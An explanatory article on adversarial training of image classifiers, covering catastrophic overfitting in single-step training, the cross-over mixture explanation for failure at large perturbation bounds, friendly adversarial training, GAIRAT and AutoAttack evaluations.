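# Catastrophic overfitting and the cross-over mixture problem: why adversarial training of image classifiers collapses

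## How adversarial training works and two ways it fails

Adversarial training is a way to make image classifiers harder to fool. An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". A small, deliberate change to the pixels can make it choose the wrong class. In adversarial training, an attack program alters each batch of training pictures to increase the current network's error, and the network then learns the correct labels for the altered pictures. The idea dates from 2014, and Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, still count it among the most effective defences.

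The method can collapse in two ways. When the permitted changes are large, the standard version can produce a network that does badly on both altered and unaltered pictures. With a version that uses less compute, the network can lose all resistance to strong attacks partway through training, within one pass over the data, while its accuracy against the attack used in training goes up. Researchers call this sudden loss catastrophic overfitting.

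### Adversarial examples and the perturbation bound

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that even a linear model has them. Suppose the model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, and an attacker may change each value by at most ε. The attacker shifts the output most by moving every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With $n$ input values and weights of average size $m$, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. For a fixed ε, this shift grows with the number of input values, so many tiny changes can add up to a big one. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 3,072 input values, so at ε = 8/255 the output can shift by about $96m$.

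Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. On a preprocessed version of the CIFAR-10 picture set, with ε = 0.1, their perturbations gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87.15%. The network was also confident in its mistakes, with an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong labels. (The preprocessing changed the scale of the pixels, so that 0.1 does not compare directly with the bounds below.)

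The perturbation bound, ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to eight levels. A value of 3 can drop only to 0, because the result must still be a valid image. Many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and write the same bound as 0.031. The bound applies to each value separately, so every value in the image may change. It is a limit on the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the perturbation δ, which is the largest absolute value among its entries: $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$.

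Four sets of labelled pictures recur in these experiments:

- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of pictures, spread over a hundred classes.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of digits cropped from photographs of house fronts, also at 32 by 32 pixels.
- Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels, taken from the much larger ImageNet collection.

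### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the network's prediction gets worse. Adversarial training puts a maximum inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a picture from the data $D$, $y$ is its correct label and $f_\theta$ is the network. The inner problem is to find the permitted perturbation of one picture that gives the highest loss under the current weights. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the average of these highest losses.

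The inner problem is the computationally demanding part. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that solving it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. The loss surface also has many local peaks, so a search that climbs uphill may stop well short of the highest one. Each image has its own inner problem, and the solution changes as the weights change. Training therefore uses an approximate attack, and the network is trained only on the perturbations that this attack finds. If the attack misses the harmful ones, the outer problem minimises the wrong quantity, and the training loss can be low even though perturbations that fool the network still exist.

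### One gradient step or many

The cheapest approximation in common use is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It treats the loss around the picture as a straight slope:

$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx \ell(x)+\langle\nabla_x \ell(x),\,\delta\rangle$$

The gradient $\nabla_x\ell$ records how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. On a straight slope the best move is the one from the linear model above, so each value goes as far as the bound allows in the direction that raises the loss:

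$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}}=\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

FGSM finds the perturbation that maximizes the loss if the gradient is constant throughout the permitted region. When the gradient varies, FGSM can overshoot a peak in the loss or produce a harmless perturbation.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps of size α and measures the gradient again after each one:

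$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{t}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

The operator Π sets any entry outside the range from −ε to ε to the nearest endpoint. The starting point $\delta^0$ is either zero or a random point inside the permitted region. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, an entry that starts at zero and keeps moving in the same direction reaches its limit in four steps, and later steps can move it back if the gradient changes sign. PGD-K means K such steps. For testing, researchers often add random restarts, which repeat the search from new starting points. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, tested their networks with 50 steps and ten restarts.

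PGD training takes more computation than FGSM training because it computes more gradients. Ordinary training computes one gradient per batch of pictures, to update the weights. FGSM adds one for the attack, making two. PGD-K adds K, so PGD-10 computes eleven, five and a half times as many as FGSM. Running time also depends on other factors. When Pan and Yao trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, for a hundred passes over CIFAR-10, the run took 1,996 seconds with FGSM and 6,954 seconds with PGD.

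In the literature, "standard adversarial training" means training on multi-step PGD examples. Single-step adversarial training uses one gradient step. Most methods in the wider family called fast adversarial training, which aim to reduce computation, are single-step.

### Measuring accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack has altered them within a set bound, and it means little unless both the attack and the bound are named. A longer or better search might find a harmful perturbation that the attack missed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the network's real resistance. Pan and Yao's PGD-trained network had a clean accuracy of 85.35% on CIFAR-10. At a bound of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 48.35% against PGD-10, 46.31% against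 PGD-50 and 44.33% against a stricter test called AutoAttack.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack because researchers kept overestimating their own defences. They blamed two features of ordinary PGD in particular: its fixed step size and its reliance on cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these replaces cross-entropy with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the network's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries out up to 5,000 changes per picture. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four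 attacks fail. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, robust accuracy was lower than published for all but two, and for 13 it dropped by more than ten percentage points.

Much of that overestimation comes from gradient masking, in which a network's gradients no longer lead an attack to harmful perturbations, although such perturbations still exist. Extreme confidence is enough to cause it. If a network gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1, the cross-entropy gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero for nearly every pixel value. When they divided the network's raw scores by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted classes, PGD worked again.

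*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on some form of gradient masking. Its attacks broke six of these completely and the other partially. Standard adversarial training withstood the same scrutiny, with a PGD-trained network keeping 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of 0.031. One warning sign the paper lists is that single-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones, since a longer search should never do worse.

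### Two collapses with different symptoms

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, measured how adversarial training fails at large bounds. They trained ResNet-18 networks with ten-step PGD, each at a different bound, from 0.03 to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.01 to 0.06 on SVHN. They then tested every network against the same attacks, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for SVHN. Clean accuracy fell as the training bound grew. Robust accuracy rose slightly, then dropped sharply once the training bound passed about 0.06 on CIFAR-10 (roughly 15/255) or 0.03 on SVHN (roughly 8/255). They attributed the failure to a "cross-over mixture", in which the adversarial examples of one class end up among the natural examples of another. The failure is also visible during training, since Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep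 Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that the training loss does not come down at large bounds.

Catastrophic overfitting, which Wong and colleagues named in 2020, gives no such signal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked one ResNet-18 during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass over the training data), its accuracy on test pictures under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Clean accuracy can rise too. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated this kind of training with closely spaced measurements and found that clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% over the hundred batches that contained the collapse.

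| | Failure at large bounds | Catastrophic overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Attack used in training | Multi-step PGD | Usually a single step, such as FGSM |
| Where it shows | Between networks trained at different bounds | Within one training run, often inside a single epoch |
| Clean accuracy | Falls | Holds or rises |
| Accuracy under FGSM | Falls | Holds or jumps |
| Accuracy under multi-step PGD | Falls | Drops to near zero |
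| Training loss | Stays high | Gives no alarm |

The two failures affect different parts of the min-max objective. In catastrophic overfitting, the inner maximization breaks down. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so one step was nearly as effective as many. Afterwards, the single step found almost no adversarial perturbations, and the network was in effect training on harmless images. Pan describes this end state as gradient masking. The masking is only partial because PGD-10 still defeats the network, so the warning sign of a single-step attack beating a longer one never appears. At large perturbation bounds, the outer minimization stalls. The attack still produces high-loss examples, but training cannot find weights that fit them.

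Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, define catastrophic overfitting as overfitting to the weaker attack, whereas "overfitting" normally means that a model does well on its training data and worse on new data. The jump in FGSM accuracy appears on test pictures as well as training pictures, so a held-out test set exposes the problem only if someone also runs a stronger attack on it.

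Adversarial training can also overfit in the usual sense, which is called robust overfitting. During a long run, robust accuracy on test pictures slowly declines even as the network continues to improve on its training pictures. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter drew attention to this in 2020 and recommended stopping training early. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether it was the same problem as catastrophic overfitting. They ran FGSM training for up to 200 epochs with an added penalty that prevents the sudden collapse. The collapse did not occur, but robust accuracy on the test set still fell slightly when training went beyond 30 epochs. They concluded that the two problems need separate remedies.

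The abbreviation FAT has two meanings in this literature, which has made the two failures easier to confuse. Zhang and colleagues use it for friendly adversarial training, a remedy they proposed for the failure at large bounds that stops the PGD attack soon after it fools the network. Pan uses it for fast adversarial training, as do Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. When Zhao and colleagues write that FAT is prone to catastrophic overfitting, they are referring to the fast methods, not to friendly adversarial training.

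## Friendly adversarial training and the cross-over mixture explanation

Zhang and colleagues attributed the failure at large bounds to where PGD leaves its examples. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one per class, separated by decision boundaries. PGD climbs the loss for a fixed number of steps, regardless of what the network predicts. The loss can keep rising after an example crosses a boundary, so the remaining steps carry the example deeper into the other class's region. In the two-class sketch that opens their paper, the examples are well past the boundary from step 6 of 10 onwards and end up among the natural examples of the other class. The network then has to give these adversarial examples their original label while giving the natural examples around them a different one. Zhang and colleagues argue that this cross-over mixture makes training extremely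 difficult and sometimes makes it fail.

Training can correct for an adversarial image that crosses the network's current boundary, as long as the attack cannot move the two classes past each other. In a one-pixel example, an image from one class sits at 0.40, an image from the other sits at 0.50, and the network's boundary is at 0.42. With a bound of 0.04, an attack can move the first image up to 0.44, where the network misclassifies it. Training can fix this by shifting the boundary to 0.45, because the second image can only come down to 0.46. With a bound of 0.06, the first image can reach 0.46 and the second 0.44, so they pass each other and no boundary classifies both correctly.

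The permitted regions around two natural images overlap only if no pixel value differs between them by more than 2ε. Standard adversarial training fails on CIFAR-10 at an ε of about 15/255, where overlap requires every difference to be at most 30/255. The next section covers measurements of whether images of different classes come that close. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the mixing may not be apparent in the input space and may occur instead in the output of a network's intermediate layers.

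### Looking for the mixture in hidden layers

To show this, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network, with six convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, to tell apart the bird and deer classes of CIFAR-10. They warmed it up on natural images, then introduced adversarial versions made by PGD-20 with a bound of 0.031 and a step size of 0.007. For each image, they recorded the output of layer 7, the last layer before the class scores. They reduced these outputs to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most.

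The two classes formed separate clouds on natural images but mixed heavily on the PGD-20 examples. They mixed much less when the attack stopped as soon as the network made a mistake. The pattern was similar in layers 6 and 8, under a second projection technique, and in a 41-layer Wide ResNet (a residual network with more channels per layer than usual) trained on all ten classes.

These plots are weak evidence for the explanation. A network trained only on natural images has almost no resistance to attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results, lists one with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at 8/255. Only one layer separates layer 7 from the class scores, so an attack that makes a bird score as a deer has to move its layer-7 output towards the deer side. Mixing at that depth therefore shows little more than that the attack succeeded. The shortened attack also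 produces less mixing largely because its stopping rule leaves examples just past the boundary.

Both sets of plots also use a bound of 0.031, at which standard adversarial training works, so they show mixing that training later overcomes. A plot from a failed run, at a bound of 0.1 for instance, would have been more informative.

### A modified objective

The remedy, friendly adversarial training, changes the inner problem of the min-max objective. Instead of the permitted perturbation with the highest loss, Zhang and colleagues look for the one with the lowest loss among those that the network gets wrong by a set margin ρ:

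$$\tilde{x}=\arg\min_{\|\tilde{x}-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(f(\tilde{x}),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(f(\tilde{x}),y)-\min_{y'}\,\ell(f(\tilde{x}),y')\ \ge\ \rho$$

The second term of the constraint is the loss the network would have if its predicted class were correct. The gap between the two terms is zero when the network is correct and grows as it becomes more confident in a wrong class. With cross-entropy, the gap is the logarithm of the predicted class's probability divided by the true class's probability. If there are two classes and ρ is 0.1, the network assigns the true class a probability of about 47.5% on the chosen example, which gives a loss of about 0.74. A full attack that lowers this probability to 1% produces a loss of 4.6. If no permitted perturbation causes a misclassification, the method uses the one with the highest loss, as in standard adversarial training.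 The outer minimization over the weights does not change.

Solving this exactly would be no easier than solving the original inner problem, so the method approximates it by stopping PGD early. In the algorithm, PGD-K-τ, K is the number of steps remaining and τ is the number of extra steps allowed after the network misclassifies the input.

1. Start from the natural image, with no random displacement.
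2. If K is above zero, run the network on the current version of the image. If K is zero, return that version.
3. If the prediction is wrong and τ is zero, stop and return the current version.
4. If the prediction is wrong and τ is above zero, subtract one from τ.
5. Take an ordinary PGD step, and clip the result to the permitted region.
6. Subtract one from K and go back to line 2.

Suppose K = 10, the bound is 0.031, the step size is 0.007, and step 3 is the first to push the image over the decision boundary. The prediction is correct at the first three checks, so the algorithm takes three steps whatever the value of τ. The prediction is wrong at the fourth check.

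| Setting | What follows the fourth check | Steps taken | Largest possible change to a pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0 | The attack stops | 3 | 0.021 |
| τ = 1 | τ drops to 0, the attack takes one more step, and the fifth check stops it | 4 | 0.028 |
| τ = K = 10 | τ drops by one at each check but never blocks a step | 10 | 0.031 |

The last row is ordinary PGD-10, so standard adversarial training is the special case τ = K. The τ = 1 row assumes that the image is still misclassified after step 4. If that step made the network classify it correctly again, the attack would continue until the network misclassified it again.

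If τ is zero and the network already misclassifies the natural image, the attack stops at the first check and the network trains on the unaltered image. An untrained network with ten classes misclassifies about nine in ten images, so early training with τ = 0 uses mostly natural images.

Zhang and colleagues describe τ times the step size as an approximation to ρ. The approximation can only be loose, because τ times the step size is a distance in pixel values and ρ is a difference in loss. A step of the same size may barely change the loss on one image but change it a lot on another.

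They tried every τ from 0 to 10 at a training bound of 8/255, with five runs each for the small network and for ResNet-18. Clean accuracy fell steadily as τ grew. Robust accuracy at 8/255 under FGSM, PGD and the C&W attack described below rose at first, then levelled off from about τ = 2. They concluded that τ values from 0 to 3 are enough. Stopping early also saves computation, since the image in the table needs three gradients at τ = 0 rather than ten. The saving shrinks during training because the attack runs for longer as the network becomes harder to fool.

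### The risk bound

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem in support of the method. It concerns the robust risk $R_{\text{rob}}$, the probability that a random image has at least one misclassified point somewhere in its permitted region. For any classifier, and any non-negative loss that is at least 1 on every mistake,

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(X),Y)\;+\;\mathbb{E}\,\ell^*(f(X'),Y)$$

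Here $\ell^*$ is the smallest loss among the misclassified points in the region, plus ρ. If the region has no such point, $\ell^*$ is the largest loss in it. (Cross-entropy meets the condition on the loss if the logarithm is to base 2. With the natural logarithm, a tie between two classes costs only 0.69.)

The average of $\ell^*$ is at least the robust risk, which is the share of images with a misclassified point. If an image has such a point, the smallest loss among its misclassified points is at least 1, so $\ell^*$ is at least 1. Otherwise, $\ell^*$ is at least 0. The second term bounds the robust risk by itself, and the plain version of friendly training minimizes only that term. The bound is tighter than one that uses the largest loss throughout, because the smallest loss on a mistake is never more than the largest.

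So low friendly loss guarantees low robust risk if the search finds a misclassified point whenever one exists, which PGD may fail to do. The theorem holds for any classifier, even an untrained one. It does not address whether gradient descent can reduce the loss, which is the problem at large bounds, and it does not involve the cross-over mixture. A tighter upper limit on a quantity is also not necessarily a better thing to minimize, so the theorem is compatible with friendly training but gives no reason to expect it to beat the standard method.

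### Raising the training bound

The main experimental support is the sweep of training bounds on ResNet-18, in which standard training failed above about 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on SVHN. Zhang and colleagues ran friendly training with τ = 0, 1 and 3 over the same ranges, up to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on SVHN. Friendly training had higher clean accuracy than standard training, and the gap widened as the bound grew. Its robust accuracy under PGD-20 did not collapse at bounds where standard training had, even when they doubled the test bounds to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 8/255 on SVHN.

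Of the three settings, τ = 0 gave the best clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy. With τ = 3, performance on CIFAR-10 declined once the training bound passed 0.09. The researchers suspected that three extra steps were enough to bring back the cross-over mixture. This fits their explanation, since τ = 3 is closest to standard adversarial training.

This result also fits a simpler explanation, that friendly training uses smaller perturbations than its stated bound suggests. In this sweep the step size was a tenth of the bound and K was 10, so an attack that stops after three steps uses at most three tenths of the bound. At a nominal bound of 0.15 that is 0.045, which is below the 0.06 where standard training breaks down. Some of friendly training's resistance to collapse must therefore come from its smaller perturbations. Attacks take more steps as the network improves, so the gap between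 actual and stated size changes during a run and differs between images. The sweep did not compare friendly training with standard training at the same average perturbation size. Doing so would separate the effect of staying near the decision boundary from the effect of a weaker attack.

Measured robustness also depends on the test attack. Besides PGD with cross-entropy, Zhang and colleagues used a version of Carlini and Wagner's C&W attack, which takes the same kind of steps but maximizes the gap between the highest wrong class's raw score and the true class's. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under this attack declined for both training methods once the training bound exceeded about 0.075, even while friendly training's accuracy under ordinary PGD was rising. They explained that a network trained on PGD examples learns to resist PGD but may not resist an attack that searches in other directions. But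 when the two accuracies differ, the lower one, here under C&W, is the better estimate of robustness, and it shows friendly training losing robustness well before the bound reaches 0.15.

### Wide ResNet results

For their main results, Zhang and colleagues used larger Wide ResNets and raised τ from zero during training. They also applied early stopping to two variants of standard adversarial training. TRADES trains on natural images and adds a penalty, weighted by β, when the network's predictions for an image and its altered copy differ. MART is similar but puts more of the penalty on natural images the network gets wrong. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent. The bounds in its second column are training bounds, and every test used a bound of about 8/255.

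| Base method | Version | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | 87.30 | 45.80 | 46.80 |
| Standard | Friendly, 8/255 | 89.34 | 46.13 | 46.82 |
| Standard | Friendly, 16/255 | 87.00 | 49.86 | 48.65 |
| TRADES (β = 6) | Original | 84.92 | 56.61 | 54.47 |
| TRADES (β = 6) | Friendly, 8/255 | 86.60 | 55.98 | 54.29 |
| TRADES (β = 6) | Friendly, 16/255 | 84.39 | 57.12 | 54.36 |
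| MART | Original | 83.62 | 58.24 | 53.67 |
| MART | Friendly, 8/255 | 86.40 | 57.89 | 52.28 |
| MART | Friendly, 16/255 | 84.39 | 59.13 | 52.85 |

Friendly training at 8/255 raised clean accuracy by about two to three points in each case. Training at 16/255 lost most or all of that gain but improved accuracy under PGD-20. Compared with standard training, it had four points more robust accuracy under PGD-20 and nearly the same clean accuracy. The gain under C&W was less than half as large, and for TRADES and MART it disappeared or became a loss.

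The standard row is also an unreliable baseline, because Zhang and colleagues copied it from an earlier paper instead of training that network themselves. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the settings used in dozens of such papers and found them highly inconsistent. A slightly different weight decay, the penalty that keeps a network's weights small, could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points, which is more than any difference in the table between a friendly version and its original.

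### What AutoAttack found

Pang and colleagues retrained models with friendly adversarial training under one fixed recipe, changing only the stopping rule, and tested them at 8/255. On ResNet-18, standard adversarial training reached 82.52% clean accuracy, 53.58% under PGD-10 and 48.51% under AutoAttack. The three friendly runs each raised τ by one at a different pair of epochs. Clean accuracy rose to between 85.67% and 86.56%, PGD-10 accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, and AutoAttack accuracy fell to between 45.96% and 46.60%. On a Wide ResNet, clean accuracy rose from 86.07% to more than 88%, while AutoAttack accuracy fell from 52.19% to between 49.44% and 50.19%.

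These runs did not support the original claim that a model can be adversarially robust without losing clean accuracy. Gaining two to four points of clean accuracy meant losing roughly two to three points of robust accuracy, and most of that loss did not show up under PGD-10.

The robustness of friendly adversarial training does not seem to come from serious gradient masking. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) attacked several defences after rescaling the network's raw scores, as Croce and Hein had done. With a factor of 10, the measured accuracy of a friendly network at a bound of 0.031 rose from 46.79% to 68.63%, so the modified attack was weaker than plain PGD-20. Standard adversarial training behaved the same way. The friendly network is robust, though slightly less so than its accuracy under PGD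 suggests.

The retraining by Pang and colleagues kept the training bound at 8/255, so it doesn't test the claim about large bounds. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) comes closer to testing it. It reports AutoAttack results at 16/255 for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, after trying several training bounds for each method and keeping the best. Friendly training had 84.36% clean accuracy, 48.14% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 14.22% at 16/255. Standard adversarial training had 79.38%, 48.68% and 17.00%. Friendly training was therefore about five points more accurate on clean images and only about half a point less robust at 8/255. At 16/255, where the mixture explanation predicts its greatest advantage, it was nearly three points less robust. The networks sit at different points on the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, so these results don't clearly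 refute the explanation, but they don't support the idea that stopping the attack early makes networks robust to large perturbations.

A network that Zhang and colleagues released themselves does better. RobustBench lists it at 84.52% clean accuracy and 53.51% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The listing does not specify the variant, though the clean accuracy is close to that of the friendly TRADES network trained at 16/255. The original TRADES network scores 53.08% at the slightly smaller bound of 0.031. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with a higher weight decay and without stopping the attack early, it reached 54.28% at 0.031. The friendly network's advantage of 0.43 points over the original is smaller than the 1.2-point gain from changing weight decay, a routine setting.

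Later researchers have mostly valued the method for its balance of the two accuracies. For example, *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) uses it to represent adversarial training as a whole, citing its good trade-off and earlier evidence that it works on both convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

### Strengthening the attack gradually

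Friendly training can also be seen as a curriculum, a training scheme that starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the average number of gradients their attack needed rose during training, with small jumps when they lowered the learning rate. The attack becomes stronger because the network does, so researchers don't have to schedule the increase.

Earlier curricula required someone to decide when to raise the difficulty. In curriculum adversarial training (2018), Qi-Zhi Cai, Chang Liu and Dawn Song increased the number of PGD steps as training went on. Dynamic adversarial training (2019), by Yisen Wang and co-authors, controlled how close the attack came to converging on a peak of the loss. On a Wide ResNet, curriculum training had 77.43% clean accuracy and 46.06% under PGD-20 at 0.031, and dynamic training had 85.03% and 48.70%. Friendly training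 at 16/255 has higher accuracy than either on both measures, although these figures also come from the earlier paper.

Another option is to raise the perturbation bound itself gradually during training. Pang and colleagues increased it linearly from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs, and AutoAttack accuracy on ResNet-18 stayed within 0.4 points of the 48.51% they got without a warm-up. The small difference is unsurprising, because training at 8/255 succeeds without a warm-up.

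At larger bounds, the result of adversarial training depends heavily on the initial weights. When training began from random weights, Shaeiri and colleagues could not fix the high training loss by changing the architecture, the optimizer or the PGD settings. They then took a ResNet-50 already adversarially trained at 8/255 and trained it for five more epochs at 16/255. It reached 75% clean accuracy and 32% accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack at 16/255, compared with 18% under the same attack for the network trained only at 8/255. Starting from a network trained on natural images did not help. They also proposed raising the bound step by step within a single run. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this gave 91% accuracy under PGD at a bound of 0.4, where training from random weights fails.

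The warm start counts against the simplest form of the cross-over explanation. The images and the bound are the same whether training starts from random weights or from a robust network, so any overlap between the classes' permitted regions is the same too. If that overlap had stopped the run from random weights, it should also have stopped the warm-started run. Mixing in the hidden layers, however, depends on the weights, and a network that already resists 8/255 perturbations presumably starts with less of it. But in that version of the explanation, the mixing is a symptom of a network that has not yet learned to resist the attack, which leaves unexplained why training cannot produce a resistant network from random weights.

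When Shaeiri and colleagues jumped from a perturbation size of 8/255 to 32/255, clean accuracy fell to 33%. Accuracy under PGD at 32/255 was 16%, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes.

Gradually increasing the perturbation bound has since become common in adversarial training. The method in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* holds the bound at a quarter of its final value for the first quarter of training, then raises it linearly until the last epoch to keep training stable.

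### Stopping and weighting attacks image by image

Other methods used the same stopping rule as friendly training. Pang and colleagues trace it to the second-placed defence in a 2018 adversarial vision competition. In 2020, Chawin Sitawarin and co-authors independently developed nearly the same method, which they called adversarial training with early stopping. RobustBench lists their Wide ResNet at 86.84% clean accuracy and 50.72% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. MMA training, which also stops once the network makes an error, did worse. Its developers had reported 47.18% robust accuracy at 8/255, but Croce and Hein measured 41.44% with AutoAttack.

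The lead researcher on friendly training soon took the idea in another direction. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), or GAIRAT, lets the attack run its full length and uses the number of steps needed to fool the network, κ, to decide how much each image counts in the loss:

$$\omega=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5\,(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\Big)$$

With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image misclassified after three attack steps gets a weight of 0.98 before rescaling, one misclassified after five gets 0.5, and one that withstands seven gets 0.02. This is nearly the reverse of friendly training, which uses weaker attacks on images that are quickly misclassified. GAIRAT attacks those images at full strength and gives them more weight.

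GAIRAT also changed the explanation. It claims that networks lack the capacity for adversarial training, because keeping predictions constant around every image takes far more capacity than fitting the images alone. In its experiments, networks as large as ResNet-50 could not bring the error on adversarial training examples near zero in 100 epochs. At a training bound of 16/255, ResNet-18 struggled to fit even the natural training images. But much larger networks lowered the adversarial error only modestly, which could mean that the capacity needed is enormous or that capacity is not the main obstacle. The mixture explanation also predicts high training error at large bounds, so these curves don't favour either explanation.

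Later tests showed that GAIRAT is less robust than reported. The score-scaling attack that had not harmed friendly training cut GAIRAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031 from 53.76% to 43.89%, below that of standard adversarial training. Hitaj and colleagues concluded that the weighting causes a subtle form of gradient masking. On RobustBench, a version of GAIRAT trained with extra data has 59.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, but an earlier method that used extra data without the weights has 59.53%.

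Part of the problem is that the number of attack steps an image withstands is an unreliable measure of its safety. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an image that looked very safe because it withstood 50 steps of PGD. The attack had in fact stalled after about 14 steps, and a variant with momentum and an adjustable step size broke through almost immediately afterwards. The count is also coarse. With ten steps, images that are truly safe get the same top value as images that the attack only just failed to break. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) also criticizes the measure for depending on the attack's path. Friendly training is less exposed to this problem because a stalled attack simply runs to its last step, as it would in standard training. GAIRAT gives the image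 a weight near zero, so it has little effect on training even though a better attack could break it.

Wang and colleagues replaced the count with a margin, which is the probability the network assigns to the true class minus the highest probability it assigns to any other class. If these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the margin is 0.2. Images that the network misclassifies have negative margins and receive the most weight. The margin varies continuously and doesn't depend on the path the attack took to reach the adversarial example.

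## Testing the explanation: distances between classes and the shape of the loss

One version of the cross-over explanation can be checked without training a network. If the permitted regions of different classes overlap, no classifier can label every attacked image correctly, and the high training loss at large bounds is a property of the data. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) made the measurements needed to test this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, although they were studying whether robustness necessarily reduces clean accuracy.

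### How close images of different classes come

Yang and colleagues measured the distance from every training and test image in four datasets to the nearest training image with a different label. They used the same norm as the perturbation bound, so the distance between two images is the largest difference between corresponding pixel values.

A picture can lie within ε of two images only if they differ by at most 2ε at every pixel value. The regions within ε of images from different classes therefore cannot overlap if 2ε is less than the smallest distance between two such images, where distance means the largest difference at any pixel value.

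| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes (training images) | Bound at which the first two regions touch | Bound above which standard training failed for Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | not in their sweep |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | about 0.06 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | about 0.03 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | not in their sweep |

On CIFAR-10, standard training failed when 2ε was 0.12, well short of the 0.212 distance between the two closest images of different classes. In 8-bit levels, their largest pixel difference is 54, and attacks on both images can close only about 31 levels of that gap. On SVHN, 2ε was 0.06 against a distance of 0.094, or about 15 levels out of 24. Test images are slightly further from training images of other classes, at 0.220 on CIFAR-10 and 0.110 on SVHN. So standard training failed at roughly 60% of the bound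 at which overlap could begin.

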